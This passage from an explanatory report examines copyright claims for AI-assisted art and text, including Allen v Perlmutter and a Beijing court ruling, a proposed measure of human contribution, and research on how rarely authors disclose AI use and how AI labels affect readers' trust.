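Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won an art competition at a state fair in 2022. Allen applied to register its copyright that September without mentioning AI, but the US Copyright Office learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney. He said he had entered prompts at least 624 times before he got an acceptable picture, which he then edited in Photoshop and enlarged with AI software. He refused to disclose the prompts, saying this could be like explaining a magic trick.

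The examiner found that Allen had added "new creative authorship" and offered to consider registering those additions if he excluded the Midjourney picture from his claim. Allen insisted on claiming the whole work. The Office refused to register it and rejected two requests for reconsideration. Allen then sued.

Allen argues that Midjourney was a tool, like a camera, and that artists have always been able to adopt happy accidents as their own. In an 1884 case about a portrait of Oscar Wilde, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows copyright in photographs. The government replies that the photographer chose the pose, costume and lighting, whereas Midjourney supplied nearly all the expression in Allen's picture. It adds that nothing suggests his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th, and that at each stage he could only accept a picture or try again.

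The government's argument is convincing for the Midjourney of 2022 but much weaker for the tools people use now. The brief acknowledges that the case doesn't concern models released since early 2025 that let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. Each instruction builds on the last result, which makes the process more like Keirsey's.

On 16 January 2026, the government asked the federal court in Colorado to rule in its favour. The Artificial Inventor Project's timeline of the case, *Allen v Perlmutter*, listed no ruling at the end of August. If Allen loses, he could still apply to register his Photoshop edits alone.

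### A different answer in China

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court reached a different conclusion about prompts. A man named Li had used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and a blogger named Liu had published it with a poem, without Li's permission. The court held that Li was the author because he had made an intellectual contribution to the picture by choosing and ordering the prompts and adjusting the software's parameters until he was satisfied. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, or about $70.

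The two approaches differ in what they count as a creative choice. The Beijing court gave weight to Li's choices even though the software drew every line. The US Copyright Office would probably treat the same choices as ideas and ask Li to disclaim the picture.

Chinese courts don't protect every picture made with AI. In a later case about butterfly-shaped chairs, a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to pictures she had made with Midjourney, partly because she couldn't produce the original records of how she had made them.

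### Measuring the human contribution

Both approaches depend on case-by-case judgement. A formula could make such judgements more consistent. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose one for text in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, which they presented that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

The method measures information as surprise. A language model gives every text y a probability p(y), and the less probable the text, the more information it contains:

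I(y) = −log p(y).

The same model can also calculate how surprising the text is once it has the person's input x, which may be a prompt, a draft or both:

I(y | x) = −log p(y | x).

The drop in surprise is the information that the input and output share. The human contribution is that drop as a proportion of the total:

human contribution = (I(y) − I(y | x)) / I(y).

Suppose a poem contains 600 bits of information. If the AI polished a person's draft, the draft might account for 540 of those bits, so the human contribution is 540/600 = 90%. If the person supplied only a title, it might account for 90 bits, a contribution of 15%.

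Xie and colleagues tested the measure on AI-written news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. The scores fell as expected when the AI went from polishing a full text to writing from a summary, a title or just a subject. In two real conversations with ChatGPT, an editing request scored 93% and a creative-writing request 16%.

Three people also compared 1,500 pairs of outputs, and their judgement of which had the larger human contribution matched the measure's result in 96% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test left out pairs with similar scores and the annotators had instructions to judge contribution by the proportion of information, which is how the measure defines it.

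The formula captures part of the Office's reasoning. The leftover surprise, I(y | x), measures what the prompt left to the AI, such as the shape of the owl jug. A high score means the person's input strongly constrained the result.

But a long prompt could score high without meeting the legal test. Suppose someone gives a chatbot 80 facts about a town's flood defences, such as names, dates and costs, and asks for a report. Those details would be very hard to guess, so they could account for most of the information in the report. Copyright doesn't protect facts, however, and the chatbot chose the wording and structure. The formula also counts everything in the input as the user's contribution, even an article copied from a newspaper.

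The measure can also score a person's contribution too low. A person might generate 50 short poems from one-line prompts, choose 12 and arrange them as a sequence. Each poem would get a low score, but the selection and arrangement could qualify for copyright. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise caution in copyright cases. The score also falls if the AI writes a longer text from the same title, although adding AI text doesn't reduce a person's rights in a paragraph she wrote herself.

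They also offer a version for cases where nobody has the input. It estimates the minimum that a person must have supplied for an AI to produce the text plausibly. For the model Llama 3, they assume that a plausible output has an average surprise of at most about 0.55 per token once the model has the input. A text with an average surprise of 2.2 without any input would then have a minimum human contribution of

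1 − 0.55/2.2 = 75%.

This is an estimate of how unpredictable the text is, so it can't show that a particular person wrote it.

### Evidence of authorship

An applicant needs to show what they did, which often can't be seen in the finished work. Invoke recorded every decision Keirsey made and used the record to support its second attempt at registration. It has since developed a tool that helps other artists keep such records. Allen refused to share his prompts, so the Office couldn't compare his last prompt with the resulting picture.

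The most useful records depend on the claim. For an expressive input, the applicant would want the dated original drawing or draft to compare with the output. For an arrangement, a time-lapse video or the discarded versions could show which choices the person made. For a modification, the key evidence is the versions saved just before and just after the edit. Writers can keep a document's version history, and a C2PA record can list the edits to a picture, but neither shows whether the person copied their contribution from someone else.

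A detector score can't replace these records. An accurate detector should flag both Keirsey's picture and one made from a single prompt as fully generated, although only Keirsey's has an arrangement that the Office accepted as human-authored. If AI reworded a student's essay, a detector might estimate how heavily the AI edited it, but without the original draft it couldn't identify which parts of the student's expression survived.

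## Do authors disclose partial AI use, and what do readers make of the label?

Authors rarely disclose AI use, and readers tend to trust labelled work a little less. In a 2025 audit of American newspapers, only 7 of 200 articles that a detector had flagged as partly or fully AI-generated carried a disclosure. Readers react badly to the label "AI-generated" largely because they take it to mean that AI did everything. In a large experiment on headlines, this reaction disappeared when people learned that AI had only polished or drafted the text. But people who disclose AI use in their own work seem to be trusted less, even if they describe that use as minor.

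### The newspaper audit

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. The researchers found the articles through the newspapers' RSS feeds, so newspapers without a working feed are mostly missing. The detector Pangram classified 5.2% of the articles as fully AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked human-written and others AI-written.

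Smaller papers used AI more, with a combined share of 9.3% at papers with a print circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles over the same summer. About 86% of the flagged pieces in both groups were mixed, meaning they used AI only in part. Most of the opinion writers with flagged pieces were occasional contributors, not staff.

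The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 7%. Only 14 of the newspapers had a public policy on AI, of which 12 allowed it and 2 banned it.

Most of the other 193 writers therefore broke no published rule. Some may have used AI only to tidy their style, since a "mixed" result doesn't show what the AI did. A reporter can also publish AI text without knowing it. Russell and colleagues found an article that Pangram classified as human-written except for a quotation, which the person quoted had probably generated with AI.

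Readers still had a practical reason to want disclosure. The researchers checked 100 articles that Pangram had classified as fully generated and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of them, compared with 5 of 100 human-written articles. They did not check mixed articles for such claims.

### How far the audit depends on Pangram

Probably very few of the flagged articles are false alarms. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when ChatGPT had just become available. At that rate of 0.1%, fewer than 200 of the 17,059 flagged articles would have been written entirely by people. The rate could be higher for local papers, whose writing differs from that of national columnists.

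The researchers also ran a second detector, GPTZero, on 500 articles that Pangram had classified as human and 500 that it had classified as fully generated. GPTZero's classification matched Pangram's for 98.4% of the first group and 78.4% of the second. If the second rate held for the whole collection, both detectors would classify about 4.1% of all articles as fully generated, compared with 5.2% for Pangram alone.

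That comparison left out the articles classified as mixed, so the 3.9% figure wasn't checked in a similar way, and detectors disagree most about mixed text. Some of the researchers also work for the company that makes Pangram. The low disclosure rate is more reliable than the exact amount of partial use, because 7 in 200 would become a high rate only if a great many of the detections were false alarms.

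Comparable research in science has more evidence on AI use than on its disclosure. Abdulhai and colleagues put the share of peer reviews generated or heavily edited by AI at a machine-learning conference at 21%. That is more than twice the newspapers' combined share, but we can't tell from it how many reviewers told the editors.

### What readers think "AI-generated" means

People distinguish between partial and full AI use when a survey asks them to, but they can't do so from a label that says only "AI-generated". In a 2025 survey by Newman and colleagues, cited by Russell and colleagues, 19% of people were comfortable with AI-generated news and 30% with news made partly by AI.

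*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments on the label. In the first, 1,976 Americans each saw 16 news headlines. Half were true and half were false, and ChatGPT had written half of each group, with people writing the rest. Participants used a six-point scale to rate either the headlines' accuracy or their own willingness to share them.

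Labelling the AI headlines lowered their ratings by 0.17 points. Human-written headlines mislabelled as AI-generated lost about as much, between 0.12 and 0.20 points depending on the comparison, and the label lowered ratings for both true and false headlines. The quality of the writing can't explain the drop, because participants who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals. The label "False" lowered ratings by 0.56 points, about three times as much, so people did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "untrue".

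The second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, looked for the reason. Some participants first read an explanation of what the label meant:

| Explanation of "AI-generated" | Change in ratings compared with no label |
|---|---|
| None | −0.10 |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant change |
| A journalist chose the topic and AI wrote a first draft | No significant change |
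| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

People who saw the label without an explanation reacted much like those who were told that AI did everything. When asked what the label meant, they agreed most strongly that AI had written the whole article. If a reporter wrote an article and only had a chatbot polish it, but her newspaper labelled it "AI-generated", readers would therefore penalize it about as much as a fully generated one.

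All of these effects are small. Participants also gave the explanations unusual attention, because they had to answer a question about them before seeing any headlines. Someone scrolling through a news feed might not read an explanation at all.

### How it was made, or whether it misleads

A label can describe how an image was made or warn that it may mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in experiments with 3,223 and 4,356 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that fact-checkers had found misleading. Only some of the posts had a label under the image.

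These are the effects of five labels on belief in the post's main claim, in standard deviations:

| Main wording of the label | Experiment | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Generated using artificial intelligence | First | −0.14 |
| Altered, manipulated or fabricated | First | −0.27 |
| False, according to fact-checkers | First | −0.23 |
| Generated using AI, and could mislead people | Second | −0.34 |
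| Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead people | Second | −0.28 |

If beliefs followed a bell curve, an effect of −0.14 would move a typical reader from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to about the 44th, and an effect of −0.34 would move them to about the 37th. The two kinds of warning had a large total effect when combined, but neither made the other stronger.

Participants found the label "generated using artificial intelligence" the most informative about how an image was made. It scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than "edited or digitally altered" and 0.65 higher than a bare warning that the image could mislead. The vaguer "edited or digitally altered" would fit a larger number of partly synthetic images, but it leaves people less sure how the image was made.

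Despite the labels' different wording, people evidently draw conclusions about truth from a label about how content was made. In the second experiment, participants rated the AI label as more helpful than the warning for judging whether the content was true, although only the warning was about truth. This inference worked well enough here because every image was misleading. The experiments therefore can't show how the same label would affect people's judgement of an accurate news photograph from which AI had removed some noise.

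People can believe a post less without changing what they do with it. The plain AI label had no significant effect on willingness to share, like or comment on the posts. The Dais' *Human or AI* likewise found that small labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing in a mock Facebook feed shown to Canadians. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested policy messages on 1,601 Americans and found them just as persuasive with an AI label. Readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, but a picture persuades people partly because they think a camera recorded it.

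### What people assume about unlabelled work

When some AI pictures are labelled, viewers may conclude that unlabelled pictures are genuine. Researchers call this an implied authenticity effect. It matters particularly for partly synthetic work, because under Instagram's policy, photographs that AI has only edited don't get a visible label.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each and asked them whether the events in the posts had happened. Six posts contained real photographs and six contained images that AI had generated or visibly altered. One group saw no labels, and two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images.

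A label made an AI image seem about 9 points less authentic on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing labels on other images made unlabelled images seem about 2 points more authentic on average. Much of that increase was justified, since unlabelled real photographs gained 2.4 points. Unlabelled AI images gained 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

These figures allow a rough estimate of whether incomplete labelling does more harm than good. If a platform labels a share s of its AI images, the average change in their perceived authenticity is

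−9 × s + 1.1 × (1 − s).

The total is negative, as intended, once the platform labels more than about 11% of its AI images. Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform labels on a third of the deepfakes in their sample, and at that rate the average falls by about 2.3 points. The estimate assumes that the side effect is the same size however many labels people see, which no one has established.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Participants judged 24 posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Labels helped people reject false claims beside AI images, which they did 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But the groups with labels also believed fewer true claims beside AI images and more false claims beside human-made ones.

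To measure the overall effect, the researchers used a score from signal detection theory,

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted),

where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Guessing gives 0, and someone who accepts 60% of true claims and 42% of false ones scores about 0.46. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. So labels made people slightly worse at telling true posts from false ones, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

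In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also reduced people's belief in true claims.

The evidence that labels have a side effect on unlabelled content is weaker for text than for images. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either experiment, even though participants in the second had learned that every AI headline would have a label. But their estimate of 0.04 points was about a third the size of the label's direct effect, so a small side effect is still possible. For images, the side effect is probably real but small. It is unclear how much it misleads people about edited photographs, because Pawelczyk and colleagues' main results combine altered images with fully generated ones.

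Lin and Zhang tested science posts on 433 people and found that an AI label made correct posts less credible and false ones more credible. In studies of headlines and images, by contrast, labels generally reduced belief in false claims.

### The cost of disclosing

Authors have a reason not to disclose AI use, because doing so can make people trust them less. Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied this effect in *The Transparency Dilemma*. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that they ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and that trust fell in every one. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less if their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less if the designers disclosed it.

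*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) found that trust fell under both voluntary and mandatory disclosure, apparently because people see the use of AI as less legitimate. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) adds that trust fell whether or not participants already suspected AI.

Writers who don't disclose their AI use may lose no trust if nobody notices it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no significant loss of trust in unlabelled posts that AI had altered. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust suffers more when someone else exposes a person's AI use than when the person admits it.

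The choice then depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in an author by 18 points and exposure would lower it by 30, an invented figure. Silence then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 18/30, or 60%. Someone who had AI polish a draft has even less reason to disclose than someone who had AI write it, because detectors flag polished text less often. An author who cares only about trust would therefore tend to hide the kinds of AI use that many rules treat as harmless.

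### Do more detailed labels help?

One reply to this objection is that authors would lose less trust if labels described exactly what AI did. Altay and Gilardi's second experiment supports this reply, since the penalty disappeared when people knew that AI had only polished or drafted the text. But trust still fell when Schilke and Reimann tried milder disclosures, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the output.

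These results may differ because the experiments measured different things. A headline's accuracy depends little on who chose the words. Trust in a designer or a professor also depends on whether they did the work people expected of them, and someone who says "I only used it for proofreading" is still admitting to some AI use. An explanation can correct readers who think AI did more than it did, but it can't help much if they would otherwise have assumed no AI was used.

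*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether the amount of detail in a disclosure matters. In the study, 40 people read short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written, and the analysis covered the 34 who had noticed the disclosures. Everyone first read four articles without a disclosure. One group then read articles with a one-line disclosure, and the other read articles with a paragraph that listed the AI's tasks, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors.

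After each set, participants decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet. Half would have subscribed when there was no disclosure. The other results were:

| Disclosure | AI lightly edited the articles | AI largely wrote the articles |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 8 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Detailed | 6 of 18 | 4 of 18 |

Only the lowest figure, 4 of 18, was significantly below the figure for no disclosure. Detailed disclosures also lowered trust in lifestyle articles, from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15, but did not change trust in political ones. People checked an article's source more often when it carried either kind of disclosure, though they usually said they did so out of interest in the topic, not distrust.

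The experiment is weak evidence that detail itself does harm. The groups were very small, and everyone saw the articles without disclosures first. The detailed disclosure also described more AI work. For lightly edited articles, the one-line version mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the detailed version listed structuring, language refinement and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to the additional tasks rather than the level of detail.

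The kind of detail given with an AI label seems to matter. Altay and Gilardi cite an experiment by Toff and Simon in which articles labelled as AI-generated lost much less trust when readers also saw a list of the sources the AI had used. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the stated reason for using them was to protect someone's privacy rather than to save money. Even then, they trusted the outlet less than if it had used photographs.

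The data therefore support only a limited version of the reply. A short statement such as "AI corrected the grammar" is probably better for an author than "AI-generated", at least when readers are judging the content. There is no good evidence that it earns more trust than undisclosed AI use that goes undetected, or that a longer statement earns more trust than a short one.

In the experiment by Prajod and colleagues, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed disclosure, although 6 said that people would probably skip it. Of the 11 who preferred a one-line disclosure, 8 suggested letting readers see more on request. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) lists other ideas from the same participants, including showing the proportion of AI work and putting a "no AI" label on human articles. According to *More Human or More AI?* (2026), readers also want to know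 where a text came from when a person has reviewed it, a case in which EU law requires no label.

A label showing what proportion of a work AI made would suit a report that AI half wrote, but it could mislead people about a photograph in which AI removed a pistol by changing 0.5% of the pixels. A short label that names the change, with details one click away, would avoid that problem. Few people may click, as few did on Instagram's "AI info" label, so the visible label would have to include the most important fact, such as "AI removed an object".
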